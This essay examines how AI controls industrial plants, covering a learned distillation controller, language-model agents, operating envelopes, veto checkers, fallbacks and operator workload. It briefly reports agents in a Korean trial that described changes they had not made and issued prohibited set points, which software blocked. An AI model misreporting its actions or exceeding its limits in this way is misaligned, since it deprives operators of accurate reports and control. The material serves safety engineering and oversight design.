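The Yokkaichi plant makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant, and the Japanese company Yokogawa supplies its control system. The column separates butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature, and it runs partly on waste heat, whose supply varies. Conventional control had never handled this. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by Yokogawa, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. The AI took over these decisions, roughly a hundred a day.

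In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa describes how his company's AI system was prepared to control a distillation column. The algorithm practised on a simulator for about 30 trials, and the team checked the result against past and live plant data. ENEOS Materials defined success as a stable column that governed itself and made good product mainly using recovered heat. The column also had to run entirely under the AI's control for at least 30 days.

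Somebody therefore had to turn "mainly on recovered heat" into numbers. Hasegawa's article does not name that person or give the weights. Yet when Yokogawa (2023) announced the system's formal adoption, Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute that helped develop the algorithm, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning. For tracing, the person who designed the reward matters at least as much as the operator on shift.

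For six months the AI only recommended valve settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. In January 2022 the companies connected the AI directly to the control system, within fixed limits and with the plant's safety systems still active. The AI ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

Operators could stop the AI at any time. Yet in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study for customers, a member of the production team recalls that several operators phoned during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop it. The AI was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They evidently had the means to stop it but were unsure of their authority. The success criterion may have added to their doubt, because any stop in the first 30 days could have spoiled the demonstration.

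Yokogawa reports that the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. This figure covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the plant's total consumption. The controller coped with seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa user conference in 2026 that it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. That is a long time for any controller, and it is the most persuasive part of this evidence, much stronger than a colleague's statement in the case study that the AI's reliability is "100%".

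The company's accounts differ on whether the AI model was replaced after a maintenance shutdown, which matters for tracing. The 2023 announcement describes the AI as robust because the same model stayed in use after the plant was changed during a shutdown. The case study reports that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, also after a shutdown. The accounts could both be right if they refer to different shutdowns, but an investigator would still need to know which version was running on a given day and who had approved it.

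Yokogawa has since sold the method elsewhere. In *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025), the companies announced that several learned controllers jointly run a unit at the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The unit uses a solvent called amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Early results showed 10–15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and much less manual intervention, but the detailed evaluation was still under way. The podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Chemical Processing, 2025) also describes uses in managing heat and steam and shortening food fermentation.

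The method stopped being a special project on 19 November 2026. Yokogawa's Japanese press release of that week announced that the new version of CENTUM, its main control system, would include AI functions as standard. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article on the French site Le Fil IA, gives more detail, though AI agents write the site's articles and no person reads them before publication. It says the AI runs as a block in the same controller as the ordinary loops, and the operator monitors it from the usual screen, as they do the loops. Each plant evaluates the trained model itself before using it. Having the AI built into the control system is convenient, and will probably spread learned control faster than any demonstration did. However, anyone can work out the steam loop's next command by hand, which is not true of the AI block's.

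### A language model in the operator's place

A learned controller takes one narrow decision over and over. Engineers want language-model agents to handle events that nobody listed beforehand. At present, operators handle these events by working out what has gone wrong.

One cycle of the column's agent might begin with software converting the readings, alarms and shift log into text. From that text, the model drafts a diagnosis (a fouled condenser) and a remedy (cutting the feed by a tenth). It then calls a tool, meaning that it writes a request in a fixed format for ordinary software to carry out. Here it requests a simulation of the next half hour with less feed, and the software returns the result as text. Another program or model checks the remedy against a set of rules. If the remedy passes, the surrounding software either writes the new set point or refers the decision to the operator,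 and the cycle starts again.

The surrounding software determines whether the AI system ends the cycle by acting or by asking a human, so the engineer who wrote that software decided when the system would ask. In some designs, the system always acts without consulting a human.

*Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) describes an early laboratory case in which the plant was a small heater on a circuit board. One agent, whose prompt described it as a plant operator with expert knowledge, had to switch the heater off above 27°C and on again below 25°C. A second agent checked each answer, and a third asked for a correction if the check failed. In the general design, a safety system takes over without human involvement if the corrections still fail after a set number of attempts. The test ran for 40 minutes with each of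 four OpenAI models.

| Model | Decisions | Right first time | Right after correction | Time outside 25–27°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 423 | 60% | 85% | 949 s |
| GPT-4o mini | 394 | 72% | 90% | 931 s |
| GPT-4o | 554 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 1,174 s |
| GPT-4 | 128 | 94% | 96% | 1,337 s |

Vyas and Mercangöz stress how much the correction step helped the weaker models. For a plant, the last column is more interesting. GPT-4o was almost never wrong, yet the heater spent half the time outside its band, longer than with GPT-3.5, which got two in five answers wrong at the first attempt. Slow answers explain part of GPT-4's result, since it decided only about once every 19 seconds, but they hardly explain the result for GPT-4o, which decided about every four seconds. The more likely cause is the rule, which calls for action only after the temperature has crossed a threshold, when stored heat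 carries it further. The accuracy score measured how well the agent followed the rule, which it had not been asked to evaluate.

By 2026 Vyas and Mercangöz had moved on to the simulated acetone plant, with its jammed valves and sensors that gave false readings, and compared ways of checking an agent's proposal before it takes effect. The loosest check passed anything the plant could execute. A stricter one ran the proposal for 30 simulated minutes on a digital twin, a software copy of the plant. Another, the procedural check, used no simulation. It examined whether the agent had the authority and evidence for the action, what hazards the action carried and whether it followed operating procedures. When a small model, GPT-5 nano, intervened repeatedly, both stricter checks led to fewer plant stops than the loosest one. The procedural check helped most with Llama 3.2 3B, an even smaller model.

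These results are encouraging evidence for checks, but weaker evidence for agents. The digital twin was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and no real plant will ever have an exact copy. The researchers also stopped the process clock while the agents and checkers worked, and the heater experiment had shown what happens when the clock keeps running. Whether an operator would have done better is unknown. Vyas and Mercangöz note that such a comparison would have to give people and agents the same information and time.

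Unlike learned controllers, agents can also give false reports of their actions. The agents in the Korean air-handling plant, for example, reported changes they had not made.

### Programs that a model writes

A language model can also do its work before the plant starts. An engineer describes a sequence in words, lists the sensors and valves, and asks for a program for a programmable logic controller. These computers read their inputs, run the program from top to bottom, set their outputs and begin again, often many times a second. Suppose the engineer asks for the reactor's heating to stop at high pressure, and the model returns this line:

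`heating := heat_request AND (pressure <= 4.0);`

The compiler, which translates the program for the controller, catches errors such as a misspelled name or a number where a yes-or-no value belongs, but it accepts this line. A stronger check is formal verification, in which a tool called a model checker determines whether any state the program can reach violates a stated property. If the property is that heating is never on while the measured pressure is above 4.0 bar, the program passes, which proves that it satisfies that property.

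The program is still bad because the heating comes back on by itself when the pressure drops to 3.9 bar. The pressure then climbs again and keeps hovering around the reactor's limit. A protective function normally stays tripped until a person has found the cause and reset it, but neither the request nor the property included a reset. The proof also covers only the measured pressure, so it doesn't protect against a sensor that reads too low.

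A missing line is harder for a reviewer to notice than a wrong one, and a successful proof gives her a reason to stop looking. If she wrote the property from the same description that the model received, it will omit whatever the description omits. If the model wrote both the program and the property, the proof shows only that two of its outputs agree. An engineer who lists the required properties from a study of the plant's hazards, before seeing any code, is much more likely to catch the omission.

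When AI writes the control program, the control engineer no longer makes many small decisions that writing it by hand would force her to make, such as what happens when a signal drops out, which pump starts first, and whether a trip resets itself. However, the finished program is fixed automation, and a qualified person can read it. If someone actually has read it, taking responsibility for the plant is easier with this route than with either of the others.

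### Robots that take instructions in words

Conventional factory robots repeat movements that a technician has programmed. A robot driven by a general-purpose model instead receives camera images and an instruction in everyday language, and the model turns them into movements. This saves a great deal of programming, especially where parts arrive in varying positions.

When a robot takes instructions in ordinary language, its model can end up setting the quality standard. On a conventional line, a quality engineer would have written down how long a crack must be before a housing counts as cracked. A robot told to "put the cracked housings in the red bin" has no such figure, so the standard comes from its model's training. If a supervisor rephrases the instruction as "set aside anything that looks damaged", the factory's standard may change immediately, without the paperwork that changing a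 written threshold would have required.

Supervision is divided awkwardly between the worker beside the robot and the people who trained its model. The worker can see what the robot does and stop it, but probably did not choose the model and cannot predict what it will classify as a crack. The people who trained the model know more about how it behaves but have never seen the production line.

Some companies want to add another layer of software between people and machines. Hitachi (2026) announced in July that it would work with the chipmaker Nvidia on software through which many AI agents coordinate machines from different manufacturers, with tests in digital twins. A robot in such a factory could receive its instructions from another program, and a shift supervisor would then oversee that program. The announcement describes a development plan, so it shows what Hitachi intends to do, not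 that robots already work this way.

### What the autonomy levels leave out

Car makers describe automation on a scale from 0 to 5, published by the engineering body SAE International. The level depends on how much of the driving the software does and whether a person must be ready to take over. Industrial companies have produced similar scales, including one from Yokogawa with three levels. At the second level, the system shows operators how conditions in the plant may develop and warns them of trouble, but the operators make the decisions. At the third, the system controls the plant autonomously and tries to return it to a steady state even after unforeseen events, while people "focus on creating new value".

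Ladders like this help a buyer work out how many people a system needs, but they give little information about who chose its goals.

| System | Who sets the aim | Who approves each action |
|---|---|---|
| Steam loop | The operator, by choosing the set point | Nobody |
| Yokkaichi, six-month trial | The companies, through the reward | The operator |
| Yokkaichi since 2022 | The companies, through the reward | Nobody |
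| Laboratory heater, 2024 | The researchers, in the prompt | Another AI agent |
| Robot with a spoken instruction | Whoever gives the instruction | Usually nobody |

When the Yokkaichi column went from trial to direct control, it moved up the ladder, but the same people still set its aims. The aims can also change while a column stays on the same step. If an engineer retrains a controller with twice the weight on steam, for example, the column will behave differently.

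The steam loop and the Yokkaichi column look alike in the last column of the table because nobody approves what either does. But an operator can change the steam loop's aim in seconds by typing a new set point. If she thinks the column's learned controller gives too much weight to saving steam, she can switch it off or ask for a new one. She has less say in the aim of the plant with the learned controller, even though that plant is more advanced by the usual scales.

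### How much acts unattended in late 2026

Public sources name individual sites but give no overall count. At Yokkaichi and Fadhili, learned controllers act without approval on a defined part of the process. The new version of CENTUM will make this easier to copy. Yokogawa has deployed more than 30,000 CENTUM systems since 1975, according to Le Fil IA, but their users are only possible customers for AI control, and many will have loops that work perfectly well without it. Sakura himself advises against replacing those loops. The new version also includes a purely advisory function, which estimates product quality from temperatures, pressures and flows and shows how much each contributed to the estimate.

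Nearly all these reports come from the companies that sold or bought the systems. Control Global's article was sponsored, a Yokogawa executive wrote the one in Chemical Processing, and Gas Processing News printed an announcement. The figures may still be true, since a false claim about four years of operation would be risky for a listed company. But failures are missing from these reports, because a plant that tried a learned controller and switched it off after a month has no reason to publicise it.

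Language-model agents are further behind. Their published results in process control come mostly from simulations and small trials, and CISA places language models mainly in the office layers of a plant. Survey figures on adoption are hard to interpret. MIT Technology Review Insights' *Pairing industrial AI autonomy and human control* (2026), which the industrial software company AVEVA sponsored, cites a survey in which 66% of manufacturers said they were using agentic AI in their operations or planned to, so the figure doesn't show how many were already using it. In the same survey, 40% expected some degree of factory autonomy by 2030.

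Rob McGreevy, AVEVA's product chief, has a commercial reason to promote autonomy, yet he expects AI to remain mostly advisory for the foreseeable future, with full autonomy confined to narrow and highly repetitive tasks. Adjusting two valves every 15 minutes fits that description. The article predicts that operators will spend less time approving routine actions and more time defining the limits within which AI may act.

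## Operating limits, fallbacks and time to intervene

Nobody can approve every action of a controller that acts every few seconds, so people control such a system mainly by deciding beforehand what it may do and what will happen if it exceeds those limits. Engineers call the permitted range of conditions and actions its operating envelope.

Suppose the engineer at the column lets the agent make small changes to the feed without approval. She might write its envelope like this:

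- The agent acts only while the pressure is between 0.95 and 1.15 bar and two separate sensors agree on it.
- It keeps the feed between 90% and 105% of the manager's target.
- It moves the feed by at most 2% at a time, and by at most 6% in any hour.
- It changes nothing while the unit downstream is under maintenance.

Without the hourly limit, an agent that acts every five minutes could cut the feed from 100% to 90% in under half an hour through moves that each look small. The 10% cut it proposed at 3 a.m. exceeds the limit on single moves, so it would still go to the operator. The maintenance rule belongs to what Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call the moral operating domain, because the agent could act when the rule applies but ought not to.

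HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes normal operating limits, within which ordinary controllers keep a process, from safe operating limits, beyond which protective equipment takes over, and asks for an adequate margin between them. An AI system's envelope should be inside the normal limits. Here the agent loses its permission at 1.15 bar and the safety instrumented system stops the plant at 1.35 bar, which leaves the ordinary controllers and the operator some room to recover.

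### A checker with a veto

An agent should not enforce its own operating limits. In the Korean air-handling trial, a quarter of the agents' commands specified a prohibited set point, and a separate software layer blocked them.

In run-time assurance, a controller too complex to verify fully proposes a command, and a simple checker tests it. If the command fails, the checker blocks it or hands control of the plant to a trusted fallback. An engineer can read the whole checker and test every branch, so she can vouch for the combined system without understanding the controller. Plants have long used interlocks, which work in a similar way. HSE describes them as preventing an operator or a control system from taking an action that might start a hazard.

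The checker has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Let *p* be the pressure, *r* the fastest rise that the column could plausibly show, *τ* the time the fallback needs to halt the rise, and *L* the pressure that the column must stay below. The checker must hand over while

*p* + *rτ* < *L*

If the pressure limit *L* is 1.30 bar, the fastest expected rise *r* is 0.01 bar a minute and the time needed to intervene *τ* is ten minutes, the checker must hand over control before the pressure reaches 1.20 bar. But if a badly fouled condenser means the pressure can rise at 0.02 bar a minute, a checker that waits until 1.20 bar leaves too little time. The pressure would be on course for 1.40 bar after ten minutes, and the plant will trip before then. The program is only a line or two long, but someone who knows the column well has to choose *r*, and may have to revise it as the equipment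 ages.

A checker also depends on accurate sensor readings. If it shares a faulty pressure sensor with the agent, it will approve commands it should block, so it cannot replace the safety instrumented system.

### Google's cooling controller

In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data-centre cooling equipment, and operators vetted and carried out each recommendation. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators found this took too much effort and supervision, and that they asked whether the energy savings were possible without it.

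The 2018 version acted directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discarded actions it had low confidence in and any that would break the operators' limits. It sent the best remaining action from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a second set of limits. If AI control broke a safety limit anyway, the plant moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and conventional rules then took over. The system had eight safety mechanisms in all, and the others were continuous monitoring, constant communication between cloud and plant, and smooth handovers of control.

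Google restricted the system to a narrower range than it might have used, giving up some savings for reliability. The average saving still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later.

Checking commands against two sets of limits protects well against a garbled or mistaken command, but not against a hazard that both sets omit. Gamble and Gao were also describing their employer's system, and they do not report how many failovers or overrides occurred. Their article is good evidence that engineers can build all these layers around a learned controller, but weaker evidence of how often they were needed.

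Later developments are less clear. The trade magazine Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the cooling AI as deployed across Google's global fleet, but its summary gives little detail on how much of the cooling runs unattended today. According to Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), people in the industry still cite Google's 2016 figure of up to 40% less cooling energy, though such figures are not always comparable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it lacks a public primary source. A paper by staff of DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane comes close to being such a source, as it describes their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the data-centre one.

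### Limits that are hard to write down

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) is the best account of what writing an operating envelope involves. The paper's controller ran the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It alternated daily with the existing controller for three months at each site, and used 9% less energy at one and 13% less at the other.

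Every five minutes the program drew about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings, all of which obeyed 59 limits on the settings themselves. Another 24 limits concerned later readings, such as a water temperature, which the program could only predict. Several neural networks made each prediction, and the program kept an action only if

*μ* + *ασ* ≤ *u*

where *μ* is the average prediction, *σ* is the spread among the networks and *u* is the limit. Engineers choose *α*, which sets how cautious the program is. Suppose the limit is 10°C, the average prediction is 9.4 and the spread is 0.4. With *α* at 1 the action passes (9.8), and with *α* at 2 it fails (10.2).

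This guards against breaches only if the networks predict well, and at first they had a serious flaw. The old controller had chosen the same settings so often that networks trained on its records tended to forecast the same temperature whatever settings the program chose. Such forecasts can't be used to distinguish safe actions from dangerous ones. Ordinary accuracy scores didn't reveal the flaw, which Luo and colleagues detected by changing one setting at a time and comparing the forecast with what engineers expected.

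The building managers also had trouble with the limits. They could easily tell whether a situation broke a rule, but they could not list every rule in advance, and nobody had previously asked them to state the rules so exactly. Some combinations of limits left the program with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the existing controller broke them as well.

This is a problem for tracking. An envelope contains only the reasons that somebody managed to put into numbers, but experienced people also act on many that they recognise only when they see them. This is tolerable in a building, because small breaches make occupants slightly less comfortable and the managers can correct the limits next week. In a chemical plant, the omitted reason may be the one that matters, so somebody on site needs to be able to stop the AI system for reasons outside the envelope.

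### Handing over to the fallback

The fallback may be a conventional controller, manual operation or a safe state, and switching to it can disturb the plant. Suppose a learned controller has been setting the column's steam directly, at 0.62 of full flow, and hands over to the conventional loop, whose output is *u* = *b* + *Ke* + *I*. If *b* is 0.50 and the bottom of the column is 1 K too cold, *Ke* is 0.0325. With the running total *I* at zero, the loop's output is 0.5325, and the steam immediately drops by 14%. To avoid this, the software sets *I* to 0.0875 just before the switch, so the loop starts from the present flow and moves gradually from there.

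No such adjustment deals with the state of the whole plant. One of Google's operators was amazed that the AI had learned to produce colder water than normal in winter. If control switches back to the old rules on such a day, the plant will be in a condition that those rules would not have produced. For cooling water this is probably harmless. On a chemical plant, engineers should test the fallback from the states the AI leaves the process in, as well as from those the fallback was designed for.

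A fallback can also become unreliable through lack of use. Luo and colleagues switched controllers every day to compare them fairly, which also confirmed every second day that the old one still worked. They excluded the two hours after each switch from their analysis so that one controller's effects would not carry over into the other's results. A plant that switches only once a year lacks both recent evidence that its fallback works and practice in handing over to it.

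Somebody must also decide when the AI system may resume. HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without good justification, and the same rule would suit a learned controller.

### Stopping the AI and stopping the plant

An emergency stop button is a good safeguard for a robot arm, which is usually less dangerous when it stops moving, but shutting off power to a continuous process can make it more dangerous. HSE notes that some protective actions are passive, such as cutting the power, while others need equipment to keep working, such as emergency cooling or injecting a chemical that slows a reaction. If a reaction produces its own heat, a button that cuts all power also stops the cooling pump, and the reactor gets hotter.

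A sudden stop can damage even the distillation column. When the steam stops, the remaining vapour condenses and the pressure may fall below atmospheric. That can draw air into a column full of flammable vapour, or crush a vessel not built to withstand a vacuum. The unit downstream loses its feed, and the crew later has to restart everything.

The control room therefore needs at least two separate commands, one to withdraw the AI and leave the plant running on its fallback, and another to shut the plant down in a planned order with the cooling still on. An operator who has only the second may leave a misbehaving agent running for too long, because stopping it means losing a day's production. The operators at Yokkaichi, who phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI, had the right kind of switch but still needed to know that they could use it without asking, and stop drills can show whether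 operators know this.

### What nine security agencies advise

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, published the fullest official advice so far on AI in operational technology. They ask owners to understand AI, consider whether a plant needs it, govern and test it, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely. Before adopting AI, an owner should check whether established technology would do the job. The US National Security Agency, one of the nine, summarised this as adding AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks (NSA, 2025).

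The agencies' list of AI uses at each plant level includes some that affect safety. At level 1, for example, small pre-trained models help a local controller maintain a known safe state. The agencies warn that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because these models can fabricate plausible but false answers. This concern extends to models that only advise, since false information can also mislead the people who decide.

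Where AI actively changes control logic, the agencies recommend points at which a person has to intervene, triggered by a safety threshold, a reading from an alternative sensor or a change in the plant's state. On the column, the agent might have to stop and ask when its two pressure sensors disagree, or when the plant goes from normal running to shutdown. Owners should also set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant reverts to non-AI control. They should add the ways the AI can fail, and how to bypass it, to the plant's existing emergency procedures. The agencies also want logs to record the AI's actions under its own identity, so that an investigator can tell them from an operator's.

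The advice on data flow affects design the most. The agencies prefer that the plant push data out to the AI system, using one-way transfer where the data goes to business networks, and that the AI have no persistent access back into the plant. This leaves neither the AI nor an attacker who takes it over with a standing route to the valves. The AI can then only advise, and a person has to type in whatever she accepts, as operators did during the six-month trial at Yokkaichi. Google's 2018 controller sent commands from the cloud into the plant every five minutes, which the agencies now discourage. An owner who wants both direct control and a closed network will have to run the model inside the plant.

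The agencies state that the document imposes no requirements and overrides no existing law, and they leave the thresholds to each owner. A plant could therefore follow all of the advice and still set its threshold for reverting so low that the AI never reaches it.

### How much time there is

Operating limits and fallbacks give people time to intervene, but that time must be long enough for them to act. Engineers start from the process safety time. EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, defines this in *Process Safety Time* as the period between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act.

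An operator never has all of that time, because she learns of the failure only when an alarm sounds. If a sensor fails at 2:00, the alarm sounds at 2:20 and a vessel would burst at 2:45, the process safety time is 45 minutes but she has 25 at most. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, quote the standard definition but calculate from the alarm:

time = (hazardous value − alarm value) / rate of change

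Engineers often confuse the two. The committee revising the main safety standard for process plants is therefore adding a new term, maximum equipment response time, according to a committee member who spoke on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025).

Akintoye and Harrow simulated a column that separates xylene. It normally runs at 0.6 bar above atmospheric pressure, with an alarm at 0.9 bar and a design limit of 5.3 bar. In the simulation, they shut the valve through which vapour leaves the top. Industry guidance recommends giving operators at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond if an alarm is to count as a layer of protection. The pressure would have to rise by less than 0.22 bar a minute to leave 20 minutes between the alarm and the design limit. It rose much faster, and two other faults on the same unit also left too little time. Akintoye and Harrow concluded that none of the three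 alarms could count as a layer of protection. Operators could still respond to the alarms, but the plant could not rely on them to do so in time.

The operator has to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act, and then the plant has to respond. Suppose the pressure in the column with the agent is at 1.10 bar and rising by 0.01 bar a minute, so the trip is 25 minutes away. The operator might take two minutes to notice, ten to have a colleague check the condenser and two to decide. The loops in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulation took 8 to 33 minutes to settle after a change. If this column is similar, the whole response takes 22 to 47 minutes, and she will probably be too late unless she skips the condenser check, which is her independent check and the easiest step to drop under time pressure.

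A good agent could shorten the diagnosis, which is a real argument for having one. It can also use up time unnoticed, because a wrong action triggers no alarm until some reading has drifted far enough, and by then part of the process safety time has passed.

### Alarm floods

Having enough time to intervene helps only if the operator can use it on the right problem. The usual limits on alarms come from ISA-18.2, an American standard, and EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws on both. It sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in steady running, and rates more than two in that time as poor, because an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading start to return to normal. An alarm flood begins when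 an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should be in alarm flood less than 1% of the time.

Real plants have been far above these limits. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compared EEMUA's recommendations with rates in several industries.

| | Average alarms a day | Peak in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| EEMUA recommendation | 144 | 10 |
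| Oil and gas | 1,200 | 220 |
| Petrochemicals | 1,500 | 180 |
| Power | 2,000 | 350 |

1,500 alarms a day is roughly one a minute. These figures are old, and EEMUA issued a fourth edition of its guide in 2024, so the situation may have improved at many plants.

On this subject, engineers most often cite the accident at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes how a morning electrical storm upset several units. By the end of the morning, operators had shut down every unit of the site's cracking company except the catalytic cracker. In that unit, a vessel's outlet valve was closed, although the control system indicated that it was open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with liquid hydrocarbon, which escaped through the relief system into the flare, where a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbon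 came out and exploded. The fires burned until the evening of 26 July.

The explosion came about five hours after the upset, so lack of time was hardly the main problem. HSE found that operators had too many alarms to respond well and that the screens gave no proper overview of the process. It also criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Both unnecessary shutdowns and reluctance to shut down can be dangerous, and a firm should set the conditions for a shutdown before anyone has to weigh it against a day's output.

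An AI system that grouped the alarms by cause might have helped that day, but one that relied on the valve's indicated position would have started from the same false reading as the operators. AI can also add unhelpful alarms, as CISA warns. Suppose a model checks 1,000 readings a day for a fault that occurs once a month, and raises a false alarm on 1% of them. The operator gets about 300 false alarms for each real one and will soon stop checking them.

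### Forty proposals an hour

Requests for approval use the same attention as alarms. Suppose agents across a site send one operator 40 proposals an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes. Checking them all takes

40 × 3 = 120 minutes

of work in every hour. Two people could just manage it if they did nothing else. One person working without a pause can check 20, and after an hour the other 20 are waiting. The newest of these will wait another hour for its turn, by which time the plant has changed and the proposal may be wrong.

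In practice, the operator approves proposals faster, so no queue forms. If she checks half of them and approves the rest unchecked, she will miss about half of the bad ones, even if she makes no mistakes in her checks. Checking that many also leaves her no time for anything else. If she can spare 15 minutes an hour, she can check five proposals an hour.

The plant can add staff or send the operator fewer proposals. Suppose 36 of the 40 are small changes within set operating limits. Software can check those, leaving the operator to spend 12 minutes an hour on the other four. She then has more control even though she approves far fewer proposals, provided that the limits were chosen carefully. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* asks that every alarm be useful and leave enough time for a defined response. A firm could apply the same rule to approval requests and, before switching an agent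 on, calculate how many minutes the requests will take.

### Multiplying the layers

Engineers estimate how much all these safeguards achieve with a layer-of-protection analysis. They take the yearly rate of some upset and multiply it by the probability that each safeguard fails. Suppose a column suffers a dangerous upset once every ten years, the operator fails to respond 1 time in 10, and the safety instrumented system fails 1 time in 100. The accident rate is

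0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one in 10,000 years. These are reasonable planning figures. An upset every ten years is close to the best that HSE lets a firm assume for a control system not built for safety, and 1 in 10 is its typical figure for an operator. If the operator is busy with proposals and misses half the upsets, the rate becomes 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one accident in 2,000 years. That is five times worse, though nothing in the plant's equipment has changed.

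The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Otherwise, the second number should be the probability that the operator fails given that this upset has happened, and the third the probability that the safety system fails given both. Suppose one AI system misreads the pressure, raises the feed as a result, and also supplies the pressure reading on the operator's screen. When this error causes an upset, the operator sees a normal reading and does nothing, so her probability of failing is close to 1.

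| Situation | Upsets a year | Operator fails | Safety system fails | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Operator misses half | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| AI causes the upset and misleads the operator | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| The safety system relies on the same false reading | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

In the last row, three layers have become one, and the expected accident rate is one every ten years. Real plants will often fall between these cases. If the AI causes a fifth of the upsets and hides only those, the operator fails in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 28% of all upsets, and the accident rate is 0.00028 a year.

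An AI system can also change how often upsets happen. If a learned controller pushes the column to its trip point every month, the safety system has to work 12 times a year. Engineers rate a low-demand safety function by its chance of failing each time it is needed, but HSE treats a function as low-demand only if it is needed no more than once a year. The firm would therefore have to reassess the safety system before quoting the 1 in 100 figure again.

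HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the equipment she acts through as a single safety function when her response is counted towards reducing the risk of a major accident. If a firm passes the sensor's reading through an AI system before it reaches her screen, the AI is part of that function, even if the firm calls it advisory. If she also had a second pressure gauge, wired to the control room without going through the AI, and looked at it, this would restore most of the tenfold risk reduction credited to her response.

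## Whether operators can judge what an AI system proposes

A second pressure gauge protects the column only if the operator can work out what its reading means for the agent's proposal. Even with the gauge, the authority to refuse and twenty quiet minutes, she needs a way to tell a good proposal from a bad one, which is part of what Sterz and colleagues mean by epistemic access. The agent's sentence about a fouled condenser may not be enough for her to judge the proposal.

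### Four sources of opacity

Complexity is the most familiar source of opacity, since nobody can tell from a learned controller's parameters why it produces a particular output. Researchers developed explanation methods mainly to address this problem.

Explanations help much less when the output varies between runs. If an operator asks a language-model agent twice about the same rise in pressure, it may diagnose a fouled condenser the first time and a faulty vent valve the second. An explanation of the first answer does not show how often the agent would give the second. Engineers can estimate this by running the same case 20 times. A diagnosis that appears in 19 of those runs is stable, but it could still be wrong.

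Drift occurs when the plant changes and the model stays the same. For example, a catalyst ages or a supplier changes the feed, and a relationship that the model learned no longer holds. The output and its explanation may look the same as always to the night operator, who can check only single outputs. Drift becomes visible when somebody compares months of predictions with what the instruments later measured. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person checks single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers watch for drift over many tasks and may retrain the system.

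Vendor secrecy is a different problem because the missing knowledge exists. The vendor may know which data the model learned from, where it failed in testing and what the latest update changed, but decline to say. Explanations on the operator's screen can't replace this information, so the plant depends on its contract with the vendor to get it.

### What an explanation shows

Suppose the column's agent uses a small model to score the likelihood of a fouled condenser from 0 to 1, and proposes a feed cut when the score exceeds 0.6. The model's two inputs are the opening of the cooling-water valve and the shift log.

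| | No note about fouling | Note about fouling |
|---|---|---|
| Valve at its usual opening | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Valve almost fully open | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tonight the valve is almost fully open and the log contains the note, so the score is 0.9. A feature attribution divides the 0.8 difference between this score and an ordinary one among the inputs. The valve adds 0.2 if it is counted before the note and 0.4 if it is counted after, for an average of 0.3. The note gets 0.5 by the same calculation. These averages over every order are called Shapley values, after a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain.

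The operator learns that the score depends more on a sentence from the day shift than on the state of the valve. This is useful, and she could not have learned it from the score alone. But she still does not know whether the condenser has fouled, because a good model might also depend on the day shift's notes if they are usually right.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different output. For example, without the note, the score would have been 0.3 and the agent would have proposed nothing. Such an explanation is easy to understand and suggests what to check. However, the score would also have stayed below 0.6 with the valve at its usual opening, so software that shows only one counterfactual steers the operator towards one check. Some counterfactuals are also physically odd. The pressure controller opens the valve when the pressure rises, so high pressure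 with the valve at its usual opening would itself suggest a fault.

Heat maps colour the parts of an image that most affected the output, much as feature attributions identify the readings that did. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, a heat map would colour the snow, making the mistake easy to see.

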